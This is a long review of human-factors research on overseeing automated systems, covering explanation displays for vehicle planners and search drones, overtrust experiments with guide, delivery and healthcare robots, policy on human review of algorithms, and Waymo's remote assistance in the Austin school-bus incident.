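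Before the charts, one group of participants saw the conditions for the landing: satellite positions, dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A second group saw these conditions and had to answer questions about them, and a third got neither the conditions nor the questions. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. The AI was right in every case in the first run and in 60 percent of cases in the second, when it failed under a particular weather condition that participants had to discover for themselves.

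When the AI was wrong, people who had information about the conditions agreed with it significantly less often in their final decisions (p = 0.0006). With the most information, their agreement with wrong advice fell to around 40 percent. That is still high, but not all of it was overreliance, because some people would have reached the same wrong decision before seeing the AI's. When the AI was right, their agreement tended to rise, which suggests that the information helped them tell good advice from bad rather than just making them suspicious.

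People with information about the conditions also reported more mental demand, although Srivastava and colleagues consider the added workload small. In the second run, their self-rated trust in the AI did not differ significantly from that of people without the information, so asking only about trust would have missed the change in their decisions.

The researchers also had half the participants rate each of the six charts as good, bad or "maybe" before deciding, which was meant to make them think harder about the suggestion. These participants tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating, but they weren't significantly better at resisting wrong advice (p = 0.12). With about 15 people in each combination of conditions and only four wrong suggestions per person, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

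These results may differ from those with the Recommender partly because of what people could see without the extra display. In the Western Australian task, the map always showed the conditions, so even people with the simplest display could work out the right answer. The detailed bars mainly made the Recommender's calculations easier to follow. In the Mars task, people without information about the conditions couldn't check for dust storms. Showing people new facts may therefore protect them better than explaining a conclusion drawn from facts they already have. But the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. For example, people in the Mars task committed to a decision before seeing the AI's.

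### Why these tasks may flatter transparency

Supervising a working robot is harder than these tasks, partly because its faults can be much rarer. In most of the Recommender experiments, about one proposal in four to six was wrong, and in the second Mars run, two in five were. People who see that many faults have good reason to keep checking. A household robot that made a bad plan once a month would give its owner much less practice at catching mistakes. Rejections dropped with the 90 percent reliable Recommender, which suggests that people may check less even when faults are only moderately rare.

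Participants also knew what errors to look for, because their training explained that the Recommender could miss a condition or miscalculate its effect. After every mission, they learned whether they had caught an error. They had no other task at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, transparency did not make up for the harm done by competing tasks or severe time pressure. Someone supervising many vehicles may face both, along with explanations from several vehicles at once.

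Rejecting a plan was also unusually easy. There were only two vehicles, so Plan B was right whenever Plan A was wrong. By contrast, the owner of the medicine bottle may have to think of a better plan, explain it to the robot and check the new proposal. That extra work gives people a reason to approve a plan they have doubts about.

Some features of the experiments could instead have made transparency look less useful than it is. Most participants were students with a few dozen practice missions at most, and experienced operators might get more out of a detailed display. The stakes were also low. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar task in which people checked advice more and rejected more wrong plans when mistakes cost them more money, but their own experiment did not reproduce this.

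The most important difference is that the map was always right. A participant could discover that the Recommender had left traffic out of its calculation because the map beside the calculation still showed it. When a robot's model wrongly lists the medicine bottle as empty, everything on its display may be consistent with that error, and the owner would have to pick up the bottle to find out.

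## Drone swarms: how much explanation one operator can check

In the Recommender experiments, people judged one plan at a time beside a map that was always accurate. Someone supervising several search drones may get two or three explanations at once, about actions already under way, and the drones may have misread the scene. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested displays for this kind of supervision in DroneResponse, a system for search-and-rescue missions (*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2021).

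"Human-on-the-loop" means the drones choose and carry out their own actions while a person watches and can override them. When a drone detects mist, it flies lower and slower so its camera can still pick out people. If it detects a person with enough confidence, it stops searching and follows them, so one false detection can take a drone out of the search.

### Several events at once

The first version of the display had a map of the drones and a side panel with live video from each. When a drone changed its behavior, a label appeared next to it on the map, and a box opened with the action, the reason and technical changes such as a new speed and altitude.

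Twenty-six students from a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and wrote down what they thought was happening. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and followed it. When several events happened at once, 83 percent of the students couldn't understand or check them all. That figure may leave out some students, since no whole number out of 26 gives 83 percent. A lack of instruction may have been the problem for people who watched the failed cup lessons with only a live display, but it probably wasn't here, because these students already knew how such drones operate.

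Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display in four ways:

- The box now included the video frames behind a detection, so the operator could compare the claim with the evidence in one place.
- The box opened only when the drone's confidence was below a threshold. Otherwise, a colored border in the side panel showed that the drone was acting on its own.
- The label on the map paired each event with the action it had caused, such as mist with flying lower and slower.
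- An icon blinked when a drone needed a person to take over.

### What novices and experts noticed

The researchers tested the new version with recordings of five missions, each about 90 seconds long. Seventy-eight online workers with no drone experience watched one mission each, and seven people who flew or developed drones watched all five. Each recording stopped after a drone had explained its behavior, and participants then described the situation and answered questions about it.

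| Mission | Full explanation | Novices' average score | Novices' median workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| False person | No | 23% | 66.0 |
| Real mist | No | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| False mist and real person | No | 39.5% | 86.0 |
| False mist and real person | Yes | 32% | 84.5 |
| Mechanical failure and new route | Yes | 49% | 74.0 |

The scores cover several questions, including what the drone had done and whether its action was justified, so the 23 percent is not the share of novices who realized that there was no person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang don't report that share for any of the false events.

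Five of the seven experts accepted the false report of a person. When a drone falsely reported mist with only a short label, two of the seven noticed the error, although all seven confirmed that the other drone had found a real person. With full explanations, five confirmed the person but were unsure about the other event.

The researchers attribute these misses to automation bias and conclude that explanations made it worse. But every mission included an explanation, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. The false person was also hard to check. Most novices who saw that mission looked at the video or wanted to, and ten of the 15 comments about objects being difficult to recognize were about that mission. Some novices may have tried to check the report and failed. If so, they needed a better picture more than a warning about overtrust.

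When two events happened together, only about 20 percent of novices looked at the video from both drones. One novice reasonably gave priority to making sure that two drones wouldn't collide, but never checked a false report of mist.

Sixty-four percent of novices understood both events and actions with the short labels, compared with 48 percent with the full explanations. If about 16 people watched each version, the gap is only two or three people and could easily be due to chance. Workload was about the same for both versions. The researchers had discarded another 31 responses as vague or irrelevant, so the true rates of understanding are probably lower. Their advice to leave out technical details when several things happen at once still seems sensible, because there is no sign that the details helped.

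The blinking icon worked better. Six of the seven experts noticed that a drone had failed and said they would have taken control. However, a drone can signal for help only with a problem its software has detected.

### When the drone is wrong and confident

Opening the box only at low confidence saves a lot of reading if confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Suppose drones send 100 reports, and ten of the 20 low-confidence reports are wrong, as are four of the 80 high-confidence ones. The operator has to read only 20 boxes to see ten of the 14 errors. But the four high-confidence errors get the same short label and colored border as the 76 correct reports in that group, and nothing prompts the operator to check them.

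Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's test included this case. They set the confidence high for the false report of a person and for one of the two false reports of mist, so neither came with a box of video frames. A box might not have prevented the error, since the experts were still unsure about the mist when they had one. But the rule left out this evidence for a report that five of seven experts wrongly accepted.

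A better rule would also consider the consequences of a mistake, as Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a reported person is really a ball, which would waste ten minutes of searching, and a 40 percent chance that reported mist is false, which would waste one minute. The expected losses are 0.5 and 0.4 minutes, so the operator should check the person first, even though the drone is far more confident about it. The rule still fails if the drone is 99.9 percent sure that a ball is a person, because the expected loss then looks negligible. For serious actions, it is safer to show the evidence however confident the drone is.

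*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite rule in a simulated search. If a drone's confidence that it has found a person passes a high threshold, the drone stops and waits for the operator. If it passes only a lower one, the drone scans further and sends an alert that expires if the operator is too busy. The drone will therefore always wait for the operator to check a ball that looks very much like a person, but its alert about a real person half hidden by a tree may expire before the operator sees it.

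They used their simulation to test software that advises operators, so it doesn't compare the two rules. But an early trial illustrates how alerts compete for attention. The drones' alerts and the software's advice appeared in separate tabs, and operators felt so pressed to answer the drones that they often missed important advice. The researchers then put both in one list, in different colors.

Newer drones may also need people to check their interpretations. In *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025), a language model judges whether objects are clues to a missing person's whereabouts. When the researchers asked it twice whether a blue bicycle was relevant to a search for a cyclist on a red one, it gave opposite answers. A clue rated high for both relevance and confidence would raise the probability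 of a search strategy from, say, 30 to 44 percent, even if the ratings were wrong. But a separate step considers safety and legal concerns to decide when to involve a person, who must, for example, approve a flight into prohibited airspace.

### A formula for understanding and workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, propose a mathematical way to decide how much an explanation should contain. The best explanation Z is the one that maximizes

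I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

X is all the available information, Y is what the person needs to know, and Z is the explanation. I(Y; Z) is the explanation's informativeness, the number of bits it carries about Y. I(X; Z) is its complexity, the number of bits it carries about X. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against an explanation.

For example, suppose eight drones each send a report, and two of the reports need checking. X is which report the operator is looking at, Y is whether that report needs checking, and β is 0.1.

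| Explanation of each report | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details that identify the report | 0.81 | 3.00 | 0.51 |
| "Check" or "fine" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| "North" or "south" (each has one report to check) | 0 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The label "check" is much simpler than the full details and just as informative about Y. The label "north" is also short, but it doesn't help the operator choose.

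However, software needs Y to apply the formula. If a drone misidentifies a ball as a person with high confidence, the software may label that report "fine" and hide the details that would have revealed the mistake. Sanneman and colleagues generated their explanations from the correct values of Y, and acknowledge that explanations would be less accurate without them.

The researchers tested the idea with heat maps that showed which squares of a grid, or which colors, were worth the most points. Each map divided these into one to eight groups. Some maps grouped them by something irrelevant, such as the column a square was in, which let the researchers vary accuracy and complexity separately. Participants ranked what was valuable, chose a path to collect points and rated their workload. After exclusions, each of the two studies had 45 participants.

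The table gives correlations, with asterisks on the statistically significant ones. Distortion is the average squared error in predicting the points from the map.

| | Smooth grid | Random grid | Smooth colors | Stepped colors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion and correct ranking | −0.97* | −0.83* | −0.47* | −0.40* |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 | 0.53* | 0.24 | 0.18 |

People understood less when the map was less accurate, and tended to find complex maps more work. The link between complexity and workload was significant in only one of the four cases, but it was significant in each study when the researchers combined its two cases and allowed for differences between people. Less accurate maps were also linked to worse paths on the grids, but this link was not significant in the color study, where people had to apply what they had learned to a separate picture.

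These results support the idea that detail takes effort to process, but they don't show how much detail a drone operator can handle, because participants had no time limit and no errors to find.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

How much detail is useful may also depend on the operator's current state. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a system that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts the display to suit. They tested it with a single simulated robot that scouted buildings for gunmen, recommended light or heavy armor, and was right 70 percent of the time. The simplest display showed the robot's report and recommendation, a fuller one added a bar for the level of danger the robot had sensed, and the fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building.

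After each building, the software updates its estimates of the person's trust and workload. It treats following the recommendation as a sign of high trust, and answering slowly as a sign of high workload. It then picks the display with the best expected balance between correct and quick decisions, using a weight set by the researchers. The software never showed the thermal images when both counted equally, but when correct decisions got 95 percent of the weight, it showed them to people whose trust seemed very high, because those people were the most likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

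In tests with 197 people, the adaptive displays fell between the simplest and fullest fixed displays on both decision quality and speed. People made the best decisions, but also the slowest, when the display always showed the thermal images. One adaptive version led to better but slower decisions than the fixed display with the danger bar.

The thermal images were especially valuable because the recommendation alone was too unreliable. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy, and meeting gunmen in light armor added 20. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30 percent chance that some were there, so a search in light armor took 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23). Without further evidence, the best policy was to wear heavy armor whatever the robot recommended. Participants didn't know how often the robot was wrong.

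This method is attractive for search drones because it can show evidence in response to the operator's estimated trust, even when the drone's confidence is high. But the estimate is crude. In the fitted model, people with high trust agree with the robot 98 percent of the time and people with low trust almost never do, so "trust" is little more than a record of recent agreement. Someone who studied the images and agreed for good reason would get much the same estimate as someone who trusted the robot blindly.

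### When seeing how a model works hides its mistakes

The strongest evidence that extra information can hide a fault comes from outside robotics. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the apartment's features and the model's price, and some also saw how the model calculated that price, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom.

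The researchers included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the calculation stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to the US average, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

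In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model and could revise their estimates afterwards. Seeing the calculation no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, some people saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more than people who saw no warning, and seeing the calculation made no significant difference to their corrections. Among people who saw no warning, those who could see the calculation once again did worse.

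Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers overloaded people, who then missed the unusual number of bathrooms. This fits the results, but the display in the fourth experiment added only a few numbers, so it may have drawn people's attention to the wrong place without overloading them.

It is uncertain how far this applies to drones. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (2023), which surveyed 26 swarm experts, says it is unclear whether explanations studied with other AI systems would help with swarms. The apartment study applies better to displays of a drone's calculations than to displays of its video, because details such as the price per bathroom describe the model. Video shows the scene itself, so an operator can see that what the drone labelled a "person" is a ball. Operators also have less time than people pricing apartments one by one, so distraction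 is probably a bigger problem for them.

Two of the remedies seem worth trying. An operator could decide what the frame shows before seeing the drone's label. Software could also warn about unusual detections, but it would need a separate source of information, because the drone's confidence can be high even when its label is wrong. For example, the software might use the drone's altitude and the object's size in the image to calculate that the "person" is 25 centimeters tall.

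### Larger fleets

"Fan-out" is a common estimate of how many drones one person can handle. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes it as based on activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form, it is the time a drone can work alone divided by the time the operator must spend on it. If each drone sends one report a minute and a short label takes 10 seconds to check, the operator can keep up with six drones. If a full explanation takes 30 seconds, the operator can keep up with two.

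Such averages apply when reports arrive evenly. If four arrive together and each takes 30 seconds to check, the last one waits 90 seconds, as long as an entire mission in the DroneResponse study.

Sudden changes in the number of drones may be hard in themselves. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its color. An increase of two or four drones from the previous clip hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more. After a small decrease, people tended to report more workload than if the number had stayed the same. These are patterns in averages from small groups, and software could easily report a missing drone, but they suggest that a burst of explanations after a quiet period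 may be harder to check than a steady flow.

Cues that use senses other than sight can help with attention. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles rated their situation awareness higher with touch-based cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and their workload didn't increase. But they were rating their own awareness, and a person who accepts a false touch cue may also feel well informed.

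Language models have meanwhile made it easier to send drones out. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), the operator gives one sentence to get routes for up to five drones, then only has to check the routes and the images that come back. A successful mission can still leave dozens of images to inspect, so the paper suggests ranking them and grouping neighboring frames into one report, though it didn't test this with people. In six cases, a drone flew over the incident but the software didn't report it, so the operator would have had no report to check even with better sorting.

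## Following a robot that has already failed: experiments on overtrust

People don't always become more cautious after seeing a robot make a mistake, though an operator who has just seen a drone mistake a ball for a person has good reason to check its next report carefully. In the best-known experiment on overtrust, 13 people watched a guide robot lose its way in an office building, and minutes later all 13 followed it during what looked like a fire.

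### The guide robot and the smoke

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency after some earlier experience of it. Georgia Tech's press release *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A brightly colored robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The volunteers, mostly students, didn't know what the experiment was about. Some saw the robot take an efficient route, while others saw it enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one.

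While the volunteer was in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot, lit with red LEDs, was standing in the smoke. Its white arms pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door the volunteer had come in through.

Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that 13 people saw the efficient route, 13 saw the roundabout one, and all 26 followed the robot. However, Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people took part, that the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and that another two stayed in the room. Counting those who stayed, 26 of 28 people followed the robot.

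Thirteen people are too few to show that a robot's earlier mistakes deter nobody from following it. If one person in five would refuse after such mistakes, about 5 percent of 13-person groups would still include no one who refused.

The researchers also tried more obvious failures with small groups. In some sessions, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. Some people still followed it in the emergency. In another version, with six people, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with furniture in the way and no visible exit. Most of the six still didn't leave by the door they knew, though that includes anyone who stayed put as well as anyone who went toward the dark room. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

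### Whether following was a mistake

In the main experiment, the robot pointed to a real exit. All 26 participants followed it, but they were accepting good advice from a robot that had performed badly before, so the result doesn't measure correct rejection. Only the version with the dark room tested whether people would refuse a bad plan.

Following the robot may also have been reasonable. The smoke was in the hallway that people had come through, and they might have assumed that an emergency robot knew where the fire was. According to Wagner's slides, people tend to leave by the door they entered, which can cause deadly crowding, so part of an emergency robot's job is to direct them to another exit. Leading someone to a meeting room is also a different task from pointing out a fire exit, but both require knowing the way around the building, so the earlier failure should have made people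 trust the robot somewhat less.

According to the slides, most people missed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot. Participants also rated the emergency low for realism. Anyone who didn't believe there was a fire risked nothing by following the robot, and may have been going along with the experiment.

### How much an earlier mistake matters

People were less forgiving in computer simulations. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked people whether to let a robot guide them through a virtual maze, and found that the robot's performance affected their trust.

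*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), a review by Wagner, describes another simulation, which also varied what other people were doing. It gives the share of participants who followed the guidance when a single robot led them to an exit and when several robots stood along the route and pointed the way.

| | One robot leads | Several robots point |
|---|---|---|
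| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, and by at least 33 points when a crowd ran the other way. People may find it easier to act on their doubts about a robot when they have another cue pointing to a different course. In the staged fire, the only such cue was an exit sign, which few of the volunteers noticed.

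The physical robot also stood and pointed, yet everyone in the main analysis followed it. The smoke, the robot's physical presence or the lack of a crowd may explain the difference from the simulation. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) also reports a high rate of following in person, from a larger test. A smoke alarm surprised 112 people, and 95.28 percent followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. That percentage matches 101 of 106 people, so it may exclude a few participants. The test compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, but it did not compare robots with good and bad records.

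Wagner's slides describe simulations in which a robot that had taken a poor route could regain people's trust by apologizing or promising to be a better guide, depending on when it did so. But an apology doesn't improve a robot's navigation, so a supervisor should want to know what has changed since the failure.

### Letting a robot into a locked dormitory

The volunteers at Georgia Tech knew they were in an experiment. To avoid this problem, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, placed a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask passersby to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Signs at the doors warned against letting strangers in, and less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in this way.

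The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people. In some, the robot asked to be let out instead. In others, it carried a box of cookies with the logo of an invented delivery company and said it was making a delivery. The table shows how often people helped.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

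The cookies made a large and statistically significant difference, although they weren't evidence that the robot had permission to enter. Groups, most of which were pairs, were also significantly more likely than individuals to help. If each member of a pair had acted independently and helped as often as people who were alone, pairs would have let the plain robot in about 34 percent of the time. Having more people present therefore doesn't by itself explain the groups' rate of 71 percent.

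In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these, people helped it anyway. This result is hard to interpret. The researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked those who had refused why they hadn't let it in. The first question invites people to list worries, so it may have led helpers to mention bombs more often. Some may also have thought of a bomb only during the interview.

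Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust because the robot couldn't show that it was authorized. But people let other people in too, and the researchers cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts to follow airport employees into restricted areas. The dormitory study didn't compare the robot with a human visitor, so it doesn't show that people trust robots more than they would trust a human stranger carrying cookies.

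People don't do everything a robot asks. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a home robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a plant. People were less likely to comply when the action couldn't be undone. This is mildly encouraging for the medicine bottle case, though there the robot would be acting by itself and the owner would have to step in to stop it.

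### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a family healthcare robot. The robot tells a user that it is 4 p.m. and time to take their medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do.

The video had four versions. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated it or explained it using its records, which mentioned an iPad and a shared family account. The robot was also either businesslike or sociable, with greetings, gestures and references to earlier conversations.

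Overall, 113 people (64 percent) chose the robot's time, 53 chose the user's, and ten chose neither. With the explanation, 59 percent followed the robot, compared with 69 percent without it, but this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). Trust ratings didn't differ significantly either.

The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. Without it, half of them thought the user was the most likely source of the error, for example because of a faulty memory, and 5 percent thought someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, these figures were 22 and 35 percent. People's decisions varied a great deal with the cause they named:

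| Most likely cause | People | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user's error | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |
| A problem with the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 34% |

Of the 35 people who suspected a problem with the robot, 16 still followed it. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign of overtrust, but people who blamed the robot followed it about half as often as people who blamed the user. These figures don't prove that suspicion made people more careful, because participants chose a time before they named a cause. Some may have picked a cause that justified their choice.

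If the suspected cause guided people's decisions, the explanation should have had some effect. To estimate it, we can apply the rates in the table, and the average for the remaining causes, to the causes that people named with and without the explanation. This predicts that 57 percent of people with the explanation and 72 percent of those without it would follow the robot, which is close to the actual 59 and 69 percent. The explanation may therefore have made some people more careful, but the study was too small to confirm this.

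It is also unclear whether these people trusted the robot too much, because the video didn't establish which time was right. Suppose the robot is right about such times in 95 percent of cases and the user's memory in 80 percent. When they disagree and one of them is right, the robot is right in 83 percent of cases. But if a suspected fault lowers the robot's reliability to 50 percent, that figure falls to 20 percent. Following the robot despite a suspected fault makes sense only if the user's memory is even less reliable than the robot. In a real home, the user could check the label on the bottle, which the questionnaire didn't offer as a separate choice.

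### Which explanations the experiments separate

The Georgia Tech researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the emergency. Booth and colleagues report that several participants mentioned the lit-up sign identifying it as an emergency guide. But the Georgia Tech team didn't test a robot without the sign, and people may not know why they acted as they did. Wagner's 2021 review reports that people's recorded movements in simulated evacuations often conflict with their own accounts.

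Schneier (2016), in *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, asks how the robot would compare as a guide with a man in a hazmat suit or a panicky student. One of his readers suggests that the robot was standing in for the experimenter, who had told people to follow it. Repeating the experiment with a human guide, or letting people find the robot by themselves, would help to answer these questions.

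The dormitory experiment provides better evidence that an official appearance matters, since the same robot got very different results with and without the delivery box. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of looking official from the effect of having an understandable purpose, which the box also gave the robot. Booth and colleagues think many people may have ignored the plain robot because it lacked such a purpose.

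Danger and time pressure may increase overtrust, but people also follow a robot's suggestions without them, since neither the dormitory nor the medication study involved an emergency. *Perception is Only Real When Shared* describes a game in which people could pick a visible brick of the highest possible value. When the robot pointed to a hidden brick instead, about 30 percent picked that one. They may have trusted the robot too much or wanted to be nice to it.

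Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) suggest in *The Development of Overtrust* that people in danger may also hand responsibility to the robot. The behavior of groups in the dormitory study fits a related idea, that each person leaves it to the others to object, but it also fits simple conformity.

Wang and colleagues suggest that following a machine saves mental effort. This is plausible for the medication, but they didn't measure or vary effort. At the dormitory, holding the door for the robot took more physical effort than walking past it, though perhaps less thought than deciding whether to refuse.

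Finally, people may take a detailed display as proof that a robot is competent. Only the medication study varied how much the robot explained, and there the explanation seems to have reduced agreement, if it had any effect. In the experiments with planners for uncrewed vehicles, more detail tended to increase agreement. The results may differ because the healthcare robot's records pointed to a specific way its information could be wrong, while the planner's display mostly showed how it had reached its conclusion.

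### Making people more careful

An explanation may work better if the robot isn't also sociable. Mazzola and colleagues warn that social skills can lead to blind trust if the robot isn't transparent. They report no experiment, but the results of Wang and colleagues weakly support this. Among people who chose one of the two times, 79 percent followed the sociable robot that explained nothing, and 57 percent followed the businesslike robot that explained itself. The four versions didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.195), so this needs a larger test.

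Wagner's review recommends that evacuation robots act like authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore alarms. This could save lives when the robot is right, but it would make people more likely to follow a faulty one. The review's first principle is therefore that nobody should deploy an evacuation robot without showing that it will do no harm.

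For healthcare robots, Wang and colleagues recommend better control over who can change which settings. If a child can't accidentally change a parent's medication schedule, the parent has one less error to catch.

### Rules that assume people can oversee machines

Many laws rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws. For example, a Washington State law lets agencies use facial recognition for certain high-impact decisions only if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review".

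Green argues that such policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests people can't reliably do the checking that the policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green's argument is about people, such as judges and social workers, who use algorithms to make decisions about individuals. The evidence on robots only partly supports it. Operators of uncrewed vehicles missed roughly a quarter to a third of wrong plans, and people wearing headsets misjudged about one in four of a robot arm's paths. That is too many errors if these people are the only safeguard against serious harm, but they still caught most of the faults they were looking for. The staged fire adds little to Green's case, because the robot's advice in the main experiment was sound.

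Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that oversight can work if the person has causal power, enough knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. These conditions help explain what went wrong in each experiment. People in the smoky hallway were free to walk to the other door but didn't know where the fire was. Students at the dormitory could refuse to open the door but couldn't check whether the robot was authorized to enter. Some of them also didn't have security in mind, including one who let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat.

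A list of conditions doesn't show that anyone can meet them in practice, especially over months of supervising a robot that seldom fails. But the two positions are compatible, because Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight. He wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before they start. To get similar evidence for a household robot, researchers would have to run a test in which the robot sometimes tries to throw away full medicine bottles, and count how often its owner stops it.

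## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

A household robot that was unsure about the medicine bottle could stop and ask its owner. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, already helps its robotaxis in roughly this way. When a car meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote worker, who views the scene on a screen and replies. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a question about the bus's signals. The remote worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus.

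### What the remote workers see

Waymo's 2024 explainer *Fleet response* describes what a remote worker, or agent, can see on screen. The agent can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, look at a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and rewind to see how the situation arose. The agent can therefore compare the 3D picture with the video, but can't see anything hidden from the car's cameras.

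Cars and agents communicate mainly through questions and answers. For example, if the cones at a construction site form an unusual pattern, the car might ask an agent which lane is closed. An agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

The car does its own steering and braking throughout, and it can reject the advice. In a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published, Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla says in its own letter that it allows remote operators to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

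Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. A ratio of one agent to about 43 vehicles is possible because agents don't monitor cars continuously. They answer one request, usually within seconds, and then wait for the next, which may come from any car. This means no agent is watching for mistakes a car makes without requesting help.

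Waymo treats the number of requests as confidential. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* found that all seven companies it covered refused to disclose how often people help their cars. But Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on the average time agents spend on requests per ride. With seventy people on duty at all times, agents work 11,760 hours a week, or about 1.8 minutes per ride. The true average is probably well below that, since agents also take breaks, wait between requests and deal with collisions.

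The fleet has since grown to 4,488 vehicles as of late November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) cites reports that Waymo wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 470 agents on duty, but Waymo expects its cars to need help less often as the software improves.

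### The wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents, published a preliminary account in March 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students on a street with two through-lanes in each direction. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus was facing west, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. This is what happened next:

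1. The Waymo car, which was empty and heading east, stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three passenger vehicles heading west passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the Waymo car's right.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

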